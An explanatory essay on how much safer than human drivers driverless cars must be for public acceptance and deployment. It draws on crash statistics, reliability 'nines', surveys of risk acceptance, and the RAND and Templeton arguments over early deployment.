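# How much safer than human drivers driverless cars must be, and why rare situations are the hard part

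## What is the claim, and how good are human drivers?

A driverless car does all the driving within its permitted conditions, with no human ready to take over at the wheel. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, dates the first demonstration on a freeway to 1987. The cars remained prototypes for about three decades, but they now carry paying passengers in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

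Many researchers hold that driverless cars must crash several times less often than people do before society accepts them, and that rare situations keep the cars from reaching that level of safety. Judging either claim requires knowing how often people crash, which depends heavily on the road and on what counts as a crash.

### Russell's argument

Russell set out the whole case in a podcast interview published by the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute in New York. He said that people will accept driverless cars only if the cars are far safer than human drivers, that reaching that level depends on handling rare situations, and that a system that only copies human driving will not handle them.

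Russell judges that driverless cars must be "10 times as reliable as a professional human driver" for the public to accept them, but he cites no survey. This is a prediction about the public, and it could be wrong in either direction. People might accept a less reliable car, or reject one that meets every engineering target.

Rare situations are the hard part because human drivers are already so reliable. Suppose a car drives perfectly except in one kind of situation, which takes up one second of driving in a million and always makes it crash. The car would look flawless in a demonstration but would still crash about once every 280 hours. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gave the example of a test car that came to a traffic circle and met a little girl riding her bicycle around it the wrong way. The engineers had no rule for that,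 so they added one, and the next day another situation came up that they hadn't planned for.

Russell argues that human drivers cope with the unexpected because they know what counts as a good outcome and how the car will respond to the controls, and that a system trained only to copy examples of driving lacks both kinds of knowledge. He proposes that the car instead look ahead and compare the results of its possible actions, as a chess program does.

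Any one step of this argument could be wrong even if the others are right. If people will accept a car that is only twice as safe as a human driver, rare situations matter less. If imitation handles those situations better than Russell expects, the required level of safety may be high but still achievable. His view of the technology also dates from early 2020, when he thought the leading groups were getting closer only in good weather, in daytime and on well-marked roads.

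### Some terms

A driverless car's *operating domain* is where, on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds it may drive. Russell made such a limit a condition of using any near-term system, so that nobody would be tempted to use it where it is too dangerous. A *robotaxi* is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. In *remote assistance*, people at a distance answer queries from the car or suggest a path, but don't steer it directly.

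SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At level 2 it controls both, but the human must constantly watch the road. A level 3 car monitors the road itself but may signal the human to take over. A level 4 car needs no human within its operating domain, the roads and conditions it is designed for. A level 5 car, which nobody has built, would have no such limits. Robotaxis are level 4. At level 2 an attentive human catches many of the system's errors, so crash statistics reflect the combined performance of the human and the system.

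"Ten times safer" means that driverless cars crash at one-tenth the human rate, a 90 percent reduction. The phrase is incomplete until someone specifies which crashes are counted and whose driving is being compared.

### How often people crash

The usual starting point is deaths per mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death for every 91 million miles, the second-lowest annual rate on record. The decline seems to have continued. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. The rate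 is usually higher in the second half of the year, so the full-year figure for 2025 is the better baseline.

That baseline has changed, from 3.35 in 1975 to 1.08 in 2014 and 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic. A car twice as safe as the drivers of 2021 would be only 1.6 times as safe as those of 2025.

Less serious crashes are far more common than fatal ones. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, the last year with full counts. About 4.47 million damaged only property, 1.68 million injured someone and 36,297 killed someone, so there were 170 reported crashes for each fatal one. Per 100 million miles, 74 people were injured and 1.19 died.

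Death rates depend partly on where people drive. According to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), the death rate in 2024 was 1.56 per 100 million miles in rural areas and 1.01 in urban ones. Crashes in which a vehicle left its lane or the road accounted for 63 percent of rural deaths and 36 percent of urban ones. Rates vary even more between states, with NHTSA's estimates for 2025 ranging from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Robotaxis work mostly in cities, so a comparison with the national average would set them against a lot of fast rural driving that they never do.

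Waymo publishes a human benchmark for city streets, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The company counts the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, and divides that count by the miles passenger vehicles drove there. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts the rate of crashes with any injury for the 32 percent that are not reported to the police, but does not adjust the rate for serious injuries. Per million miles, the benchmark is 3.77 crashes with any injury and 0.21 crashes that cause serious injury or death.

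The national counts work out at roughly 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, about a seventh of Waymo's figure for human drivers. Some of the gap comes from counting methods, since Waymo counts each vehicle in a crash and allows for unreported crashes. The rest reflects dense city traffic, where people have many more minor collisions. Waymo's serious-injury benchmark varies even among its own cities, from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo has an interest in a high human rate, but it has published its method and uses public crash records.

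### Why people crash

Alcohol and speeding are recorded in far more road deaths than distraction or drowsiness. NHTSA reports that in 2024, 30 percent of deaths came in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, and 29 percent in crashes where a driver was speeding. Distraction was involved in 8.2 percent and drowsiness in 1.6 percent. The last two figures are probably too low, because a glance at a phone leaves little evidence for the police to find.

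A driverless car does not drink, doze or text, and its makers can hold it to the speed limit. The 2024 deaths that NHTSA ties to drink, speed, distraction or drowsiness add up to 27,044, or 69 percent of all road deaths. If all of them vanished and nothing else changed, the roads would be 3.2 times safer.

Even that gain is larger than the recorded causes support, because many crashes are counted under two causes. NHTSA (2026) found that 37 percent of speeding drivers in fatal crashes also had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or higher. The true gain could be larger if much inattention goes unrecorded. Still, on these figures, to be ten times safer a car must also avoid most of the fatal crashes in which nobody was recorded as drunk, speeding, distracted or drowsy.

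Those remaining crashes are not necessarily unusual. Intersections are an ordinary part of driving, and they accounted for 30 percent of all traffic deaths in 2024. The human record therefore only partly supports Russell's claim about rare situations. It shows that good habits are not enough to make driving ten times safer, but it doesn't show which situations would be difficult for a driverless car.

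### Counting the nines

Russell states his demand as a number of nines, as reliability engineers do. A system that works 99.9 percent of the time has three nines. If *p* is the chance of failure in one second of driving, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*, so each extra nine means a tenth as many failures.

Russell's example is a taxi driver who works eight hours (28,800 seconds) a day for ten years. With no holidays, that comes to 105 million seconds, or roughly 100 million. Russell says a good professional should not have a serious accident in that time. One failure in 100 million seconds is a 10⁻⁸ chance of failure per second, which is 99.999999 percent reliability, or eight nines.

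Six nines, or 99.9999 percent, means one failure in a million seconds, which is 278 hours, or 35 days of driving eight hours a day. Russell says you would die about once a month. (The transcript of the Carnegie Council interview misprints the figure as 99.999999 percent, which is eight nines.) His demand for a tenfold improvement adds one nine to the taxi driver's eight. Nine nines means one failure in a billion seconds, or about 95 years of full-time taxi driving.

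Russell uses the same scale to explain why a good demonstration proves so little. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined a vision system that detects 98.3 percent of vehicles, which he called "one and a bit nines", and said it was seven orders of magnitude short of what driving requires. The gap is 6.2 orders of magnitude if driving requires eight nines and 7.2 if it requires nine. But the detection rate is based on missed vehicles, while the taxi driver's nines are based on accidents per second, and a car that misses a vehicle in one camera frame may find it in the next. The example therefore gives only a rough idea of how far a working demonstration is from a safe car.

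Waymo's benchmark for human drivers allows a check on the figure of eight nines. Its rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles is one crash every 4.8 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, that is one every 238,000 hours, or about 860 million seconds, which corresponds to 8.9 nines.

| Crash severity, human drivers | Crashes per million miles (Waymo) | Miles per crash | Seconds per crash at 20 mph | Nines |
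|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 265,000 | 48 million | 7.7 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 620,000 | 110 million | 8.0 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 4.8 million | 860 million | 8.9 |

The number of nines depends far more on the severity of the crash than on the assumed speed. At 30 miles per hour, the figure for serious injuries falls only to 8.8 nines. Russell's eight nines almost exactly fits crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. For deaths, the national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles gives one death in 11 billion seconds, or ten nines, at an assumed 30 miles per hour.

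These rates also include crashes that were somebody else's fault, since Waymo counts every vehicle involved. Russell was talking about a driver's own serious mistakes, and by that measure human drivers would score even higher.

So Russell underestimates human drivers if "serious" means serious injury, and his target is then too low to make a car ten times safer than they are. Nine nines, taken as an absolute standard, is 0.18 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers on the same streets, including drunk ones, average 0.21. A car that just met the standard would be only about 1.2 times safer than the average human driver. To be ten times safer, it would need 9.9 nines, or one serious-injury crash in about 48 million miles.

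## How much safer do people want driverless cars to be, and why?

Survey-based estimates of how safe the public wants driverless cars to be range from about twice as safe as human driving to several hundred times as safe, compared with Russell's factor of ten. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they compared the answers with.

### Acceptable risk in China and South Korea

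In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) inferred that people want driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones from the death rates they would accept, rather than by asking them to name a multiple. The researchers randomly assigned 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin to judge either ordinary or driverless cars. Respondents marked each of a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as one they would never accept, find hard to accept, find easy to accept or fully accept. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

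The share of people who accept a risk falls in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the risk rises. The researchers fitted one line for each kind of car, then compared the death rates that the same share of people would accept. Half of the respondents accepted ordinary cars at 2.1 deaths per million people a year, but accepted driverless cars at only 0.5 per million.

Liu, Yang and Xu call a driverless car "tolerable" if it is four to five times as safe as human drivers, but they reserve "broadly acceptable" for a much stricter standard. That standard is based on the death rate that half of the respondents would accept from driverless cars. Road crashes worldwide kill 17.4 people per 100,000 each year, which is 350 times that rate, according to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018).

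People also say they accept very little risk from ordinary cars, which explains most of that gap. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and reanalysed the Chinese answers. China's actual road death rate was about 90 times the rate that half of the Chinese respondents accepted for ordinary cars and 376 times the rate they accepted for driverless ones, so they were about four times as strict about driverless cars. In South Korea, the actual rate was 8 times the accepted rate for ordinary cars and 38 times the accepted rate for driverless ones, so respondents there were between four and five times as strict about driverless cars.

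The fitted lines show the same pattern. If *X* is the yearly risk of death per person, the share of Koreans who find it easy to accept is −0.121 ln *X* − 0.891 for ordinary cars and −0.096 ln *X* − 0.752 for driverless ones. At South Korea's actual toll of 85 deaths per million people, the shares are 24 percent for ordinary cars and 15 percent for driverless ones. Although most of the respondents held a driving licence, about three-quarters would not call the current risk on their own roads easy to accept.

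The two lines also have different slopes, so how much safer driverless cars must be depends on the share of people who must accept them. The table shows how many times lower their death rate must be for the same share of people to accept both kinds of car.

| Share who accept the risk | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 6.4 |

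A safety multiple of roughly four to five would therefore satisfy half of the public, and satisfying 80 percent would require a higher one. People accept a lower multiple for less serious harm. For injuries, it averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

Liu and colleagues tried to confirm the figure more directly. They asked 120 young Koreans to imagine a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average human driver, and compared their answers with those of an earlier group who had imagined a human taxi driver of average safety. The two groups rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.61 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale. When an earlier group had imagined a driverless taxi only as safe as the average driver, acceptance was about half a point lower than for the human driver. Five times as safe was therefore enough for these respondents, but a smaller improvement might also have been enough,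 because the researchers did not test a car two or three times as safe.

The samples were not representative, because interviewers approached people in parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Many people also struggle to tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Peng Liu called the Tianjin result "not conclusive" and hoped for replication in more countries. The Korean survey has since provided one replication.

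### Safer than oneself

A driverless car that is safer than the average driver may still not seem safe enough to someone who believes they drive better than average. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked American drivers online how safely they drove and how safe a driverless car would have to be. Most rated themselves above average. Most also said the car would have to drive more safely than they believed they did before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy it or allow it on public roads.

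In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent. The median answer was 66 percent. Someone who gives that answer believes they crash at 34 percent of the average rate and so are 2.9 times safer than the average driver. The table shows how safe driverless cars would seem to that person.

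| Driverless car, against the average driver | Crashes, against what this person expects of their own driving |
|---|---|
| 10 percent safer | 2.6 times as many |
| Twice as safe | 1.5 times as many |
| Four times as safe | 26 percent fewer |
| Ten times as safe | 71 percent fewer |

Only 11 percent of respondents said they would ride in a driverless car 10 percent safer than the average driver. Based on these numbers, a car twice as safe would also disappoint the median respondent, and one four times as safe would be a modest improvement.

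Most drivers can truly be safer than average, because a minority of drunk and reckless drivers pushes up the average crash rate. American roads would be at most 3.2 times safer without drink, speed, distraction and drowsiness, and a sober, careful driver might claim a good part of that gain. To rule out this explanation, Shariff and colleagues asked a second sample of 896 Americans to rank themselves among all drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, so many of these respondents were wrong. Bonnefon recounts in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 5 percent gave themselves the score reserved for the best driver in the United States.

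People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer driverless cars, but the first two studies could not show that one caused the other. Shariff and colleagues tested this in a third study of 1,925 workers from an online platform for small paid tasks. They told half the workers that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as an example. Those workers then ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest, and were less demanding of a human ride-share driver. The study detected no change in their demands on driverless cars.

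So overconfidence probably explains less of the demand than the correlation suggests. The percentile answers also don't show how many times safer a car must be, because being safer than 79 percent of drivers is not the same as having 79 percent fewer crashes. The second study's wording made the two easy to confuse, because its example described cars that cut the risk of death by 10 or 50 percent, but participants had to answer with a rank among drivers.

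### Control, distrust and blame

Liu and colleagues cite research going back to the 1970s in which people judged a risk more harshly when it was new or beyond their control. People who are used to driving themselves give up control in a driverless car, so they may well demand more safety from it.

Taxi passengers don't steer either kind of car, so their views can help test whether people want driverless cars to be safer because they give up steering. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students and then 273 Korean students to imagine riding in a taxi, which was driverless for some and had a human driver for others. The taxi always had the average safety of all human drivers. In both countries, students accepted the risk of the driverless taxi less readily, with scores of 4.71 for the driverless taxi and 5.44 for the human-driven one in China, and 4.01 and 4.57 in South Korea. The gap in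 the Korean students' willingness to ride was larger, at 4.64 for the driverless taxi and 6.12 for the human-driven one. Giving up steering cannot explain these gaps, though losing other kinds of control might, since a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down.

The American studies used ride-share drivers for the same purpose. In the third study, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers, and a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent. Psychologists call this reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even when it performs as well as a person or better, *algorithm aversion*. Not everyone shares it. In the second study, 19 people would have ridden in a driverless car that ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, while only one would have ridden with a human driver ranked that low.

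"Algorithm aversion" names the pattern but doesn't explain it. In the taxi experiments, Liu and colleagues tried to separate two possible causes, fear and distrust. Students reported more fear and less trust when they imagined the driverless taxi, and the researchers estimated how much of the drop in acceptance each could account for. In China, lower trust accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.73-point drop, while the estimate for fear was indistinguishable from zero. The results were similar in South Korea. Fear mattered more when students were asked whether they would get in. These estimates rest on correlations between answers given in one sitting, so trust could partly be a result of acceptance instead of its cause.

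Distrust can also be rational. The researchers assured the students that the taxi was as safe as an average driver, but outside an experiment that assurance would probably come from the company that sells the rides. For a similar reason, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, favored a high standard in the early days of Waymo's driverless service. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?*, he suggested ten times safer than the average human, to leave a margin for error. If a safety estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, a car that appears twice as safe as a human driver might be more dangerous, whereas one that appears ten times as safe would still be at least three times safer. Russell gave the same number, but he was predicting what the public would accept.

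Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Liu, Du and Xu in which people judged crashes of driverless cars to be more severe than equivalent crashes of ordinary cars, and were less willing to accept them. They also cite Awad and colleagues, who found that people blame the driver more than the automated car when both make mistakes. The two findings are compatible because Awad's cases include a human driver who can take the blame, while a robotaxi has no driver.

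People may also react badly when something meant to protect them does harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) with two imaginary vaccines, one that failed 2 percent of the time and another that failed only 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. People chose the first, although its total chance of a bad outcome was nearly twice as high. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may provoke the same reaction after a fatal crash. In surveys by AAA, an American motoring association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles.

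### Reasons that are not biases

Even people who judged their own driving perfectly and had no dislike of machines could reasonably want some extra safety from driverless cars. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but a fleet of driverless cars runs the same software, so one fault can be in every car at once, and an update can introduce a new one overnight.

Suppose a driverless fleet is ten times safer than human drivers in nine years out of ten, but in the other year a bad update makes it crash five times as often as they do. If it drives the same distance every year, its average crash rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 of the human rate. The fleet is then only about 1.7 times safer in the long run, even though it was ten times safer in each of the nine good years. The numbers are invented, but someone worried about such a bad year might reasonably ask for more than a good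 past average.

An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless tomorrow and that yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. In his scenario, all 10,000 are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, killed by driverless cars that were speeding and had just run red lights. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome and thinks they would have good reason to.

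The cars in his example are four times safer than human drivers, which only just reaches the level that Liu, Yang and Xu call tolerable. But a better average probably would not make the cars acceptable. If the deaths fell to 4,000, all of them still schoolchildren killed in the same way, the cars would be ten times safer than human drivers, as Russell requires. Parents would still face a new danger to their own children, and the greater safety of other people would not comfort them much.

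Koopman's example is deliberately extreme, and he says he doesn't expect it to happen. It also raises two objections at once, since the victims are children and the cars break the law. His second example is only about who bears the risk. In it, wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall considerably, but the pedestrians have no reason to accept the change.

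A milder version of this happens in ordinary driving. A car that passes close to a cyclist slightly raises the cyclist's risk and lowers the risk from oncoming or overtaking traffic. One driver who does this may never injure anyone, but if a whole fleet does it, it will show up in the accident statistics. Bonnefon compares it to bull bars, the metal guards on the fronts of some cars. A British study in 1996 attributed two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year to them, and the European Union eventually banned them. Governments have therefore acted on quite small transfers of risk.

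Koopman concludes that no single number can define acceptable safety. He would require a driverless car to pass several tests, and a better score on one could not make up for failing another. The car must be no more dangerous overall than comparable human-driven cars, it must not put any identifiable group of road users at substantially more risk, and it must obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to.

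Bonnefon raises a difficulty for the rule against shifting risk. Today's distribution of deaths results from drivers' reflexes and road layouts, and nobody chose it because it was fair. If driverless cars halved deaths among passengers but did not change the number of cyclists killed, cyclists would make up a larger share of the dead without being any worse off. Koopman's rule avoids that problem if it is based on each group's actual risk instead of its share of total deaths, but it still would not determine who should benefit most from the improvement.

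Accountability is another legitimate concern. A court can punish a driver who runs a red light and kills someone, but if a driverless car does the same, the public may doubt that the company will suffer much. In a poll by SAVE-US, a group that campaigns on the safety of automated vehicles, between 72 and 79 percent of people in Austin, Dallas and Houston wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*, at least 80 percent in each city wanted companies to report every collision to the government. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but a lower crash rate would not meet these demands.

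Some objections to driverless cars have nothing to do with crashes, and better safety won't win over someone whose main objection is to unemployment. In a University of California San Diego analysis of answers from 4,631 American adults, 85 percent expected driverless cars to lead to job losses and 46 percent expected a wider income gap, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). The answers date from late 2021, as Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) notes, before most Americans could have seen a robotaxi. More recently, over 60 percent of Britons told the pollster YouGov that driverless cars would have a negative effect on jobs.

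### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Most people still say they would rather not ride. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and reported in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) that 71 percent would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car and only 7 percent would be extremely or very comfortable. YouGov asked a similar question in eight countries. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that 73 percent of respondents in Britain said they would feel uncomfortable, compared with 63 percent in the United States and 44 percent in Singapore, where 43 percent said they would feel comfortable.

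Trends over time are less clear. AAA's survey in early 2025 found that 61 percent of American drivers were afraid to ride in a driverless car, down from 66 percent a year before, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The share who would trust one rose from 9 to 13 percent, but it had been 15 percent in 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book.

AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars fell over the six years among licensed drivers with some knowledge of automation. Their comfort with driverless trains and subways rose. Passengers have no control over a train either, which also suggests that control is only part of the explanation.

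Learning more about driverless cars hasn't obviously made Americans more confident in them. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports on a yearly index by J.D. Power, a market research company, and a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent in two years, but confidence in it stayed at 39 points out of 100.

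In the newest survey, by the car-industry services company Cox Automotive, 64 percent of people who had never taken a robotaxi wanted one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This agrees with the earlier studies that people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, but "significantly" could mean twice as safe or a hundred times as safe. Cox also found that 55 percent of Americans were open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Pew found 71 percent uncomfortable, so unless the two samples differ greatly, some people are open to a ride they would be uncomfortable taking.

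### What people do

Economists and engineers have long preferred to judge acceptable risk from people's behaviour rather than their stated opinions. Liu and colleagues describe Starr's 1969 proposal to infer it from the risks society already tolerates. Under this approach, a new technology is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than an existing one with similar benefits, so a driverless car needs only to be as safe as a human driver. The approach's weakness is that it assumes society has already struck a sensible balance between the risks and benefits of ordinary cars.

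Robotaxi use now provides some evidence of how people behave. Pew found that 5 percent of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, while Cox put the figure for robotaxis at 18 percent later that year. Growth over a few months is unlikely to explain the gap. Pew's figure is probably more reliable, because its panel represents all American adults. Even 5 percent is millions of people, who rode while surveys were still finding that the public wanted far more safety.

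In Pew's survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the technology, compared with 5 percent of people who hadn't. Enthusiasts are presumably the first to try a robotaxi, so the gap doesn't prove that riding changes minds. But if riding had changed nobody's mind, about 30 percent of all Americans who are this comfortable with driverless cars would already have ridden in one. That seems high for a service that operates in little more than a dozen cities, so experience probably has some effect. Among Cox's riders, 83 percent said their view had improved after a ride. The best evidence would come from asking the same people before and after a ride, ideally with free rides given out at random.

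Living among driverless cars may also affect what people think of them. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42 percent considered the cars a good thing, 39 percent had mixed feelings and 18 percent reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. In Texas, the SAVE-US poll found that 36 percent of people in Austin considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston. Austin is the only one of the three cities in Waymo's mileage record to June 2026. It also had the largest share of people who wanted Tesla's robotaxi service stopped, at 73 percent. Familiarity in Austin seems to go with sharper distinctions between companies as well as more approval.

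Survey thresholds therefore support some predictions better than others. People will probably demand more from a driverless car than from a taxi driver with the same safety record, since surveys in China, South Korea and the United States have all found this. The thresholds also suggest that safety won't be a selling point for a car only 10 percent safer than average. But a company can't use them to predict that riders will use a car that is four times safer and avoid one that is three times safer, because riders don't know the multiple and weigh safety against price, waiting time and comfort. In Cox's survey, 27 percent worried that a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant.

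Passengers also seldom notice the benefit of added safety. Shariff and colleagues put an American motorist's lifetime chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 572. A car ten times as safe would cut that to 1 in 5,720, but most people would have survived either way, whereas every commuter notices an hour freed from driving. People may therefore accept rides in cars that are less safe than they say they require. Ridership, however, can overstate public acceptance, because it counts only people who chose to ride and leaves out the pedestrians and cyclists who share the road with robotaxis whether or not they agreed to it.

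## Should deployment wait until the cars are far safer?

Arguments about how safe a driverless car must be often mix up four standards: whether the public will ride in the car and share the road with it, whether the law allows it, whether deploying it is right, and whether the company that runs it could survive a bad crash. Deploying the car may be wrong even if the public and the law accept it, and the company may not survive a bad crash even if the car meets the other three standards.

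A car can pass one of these tests and fail another. A car 10 percent safer than the average driver would save some lives, but few Americans say they would ride in one. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was carrying passengers legally in San Francisco in October 2023 when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. GM closed the company fourteen months later (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

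Russell expects the public to demand that driverless cars be ten times safer than human drivers. Whether companies ought to wait until then is a moral question. The best-known answer is that they shouldn't, because waiting would lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

### The case against waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, made that case in detail in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. At those thresholds, the cars would be 1.1, 4 or 10 times as safe. The strictest policy matches Russell's factor, although he was comparing the cars with a professional driver.

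Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. In most of them the permissive policy saved more lives in the near term, and in all of them it saved more in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10 percent safer | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars become 90 percent safer | 2035 | by 2040 |
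| Cars drive 80 percent of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The argument is right that a slightly safer car saves lives, on average, on every mile it takes over from a human driver, but the number saved is small. If driverless cars drive a share *s* of all miles and are *N* times safer than the drivers they replace, they prevent a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*N*) of road deaths. With 36,640 road deaths, the US total for 2025, cars that were 10 percent safer and drove 5 percent of the miles would prevent about 180 deaths a year. Cars that were ten times safer and drove 80 percent of the miles would prevent about 26,000. Nearly all the benefit of starting early therefore comes from reaching that later stage sooner.

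Two more premises connect the early start to the later benefit. People replace their cars slowly, so starting late delays widespread use, and driverless cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. A rough calculation shows how much each premise matters. Suppose that total driving stays constant, that driverless cars' share rises in a straight line to 80 percent and then stays there, and that the early cars improve steadily between 2020 and 2035. As in RAND's two futures, reaching 80 percent takes 40 years with an early start and 30 years with a late one. Adding up *s*(1 − 1/*N*) for every year until 2070 gives the number of years' worth of road deaths that the cars prevent.

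| Cars go on sale | Years' worth of deaths prevented by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020, 10 percent safer | 21.0 |
| 2040, 90 percent safer | 10.8 |
| 2035, 90 percent safer | 14.4 |
| 2025, 90 percent safer | 21.6 |

The early start saves 1.9 times as many lives as waiting until 2040, the same ratio as in RAND's figures. Most of the difference comes from slow adoption. Even if developers could make the cars 90 percent safer by 2035 without selling any, about two-thirds of the difference would remain. Waiting would save as many lives as starting early only if they could do this within about five years. *The Enemy of Good* similarly concludes that the two policies save the same number of lives only if the cars improve quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves consider implausible.

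The 500 scenarios are not 500 independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from one model and depend on the numbers entered into it. The model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), says that it does not predict how fast the cars will improve or how fast people will adopt them. The user supplies those numbers, along with the growth in driving and the future safety of human drivers, and the model calculates the deaths. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the report.

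What has happened already differs from the early-deployment future. Driverless cars did not go on sale in 2020, and all of Waymo's rider-only miles up to June 2026 add up to less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. Companies have so far introduced the cars in small urban fleets, which they can stop or limit far more easily than cars sold to the public.

### Learning from mistakes

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about driverless cars, goes further than RAND. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, he argues that even a dangerous car could be worth testing on public roads, because after one car makes a mistake, its engineers can correct the software in the whole fleet, sometimes within weeks, and rival companies can learn from the same crash. Human drivers learn almost nothing from a fatal crash that someone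 else causes.

He imagines a car that kills someone every million miles, 80 times the rate of human drivers. Over 100 million miles of testing, it would kill 100 people. If the testing eventually produced a car that went 500 million miles between deaths, a fleet of them driving a trillion miles a year would kill 2,000 people annually, compared with 12,500 for human drivers. The testing would then save 10,500 lives for each year it brought the mature fleet forward.

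On these figures, the 100 deaths would be worth risking for even a 1 percent chance of gaining a year. That reasoning would permit almost anything that might speed up development. Templeton doesn't accept that conclusion and instead recommends "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", which means taking risks only where they speed up development and spending money to avoid them where possible. He also concedes that the deaths in testing will have achieved nothing if nobody ever builds a driverless car that is safer than a human driver.

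Companies can learn from a car's errors without accepting the danger that this argument assumes is necessary. A trained safety driver can take over when the car errs, and the engineers still find out about the error. Templeton's own example is Waymo, which had by then driven 10 million miles, mostly with safety drivers, and caused one minor accident. He thinks the safety drivers probably sped up development, since they record mistakes. Test tracks and simulators can supply some of the remaining experience, although he doubts that they can replace public roads.

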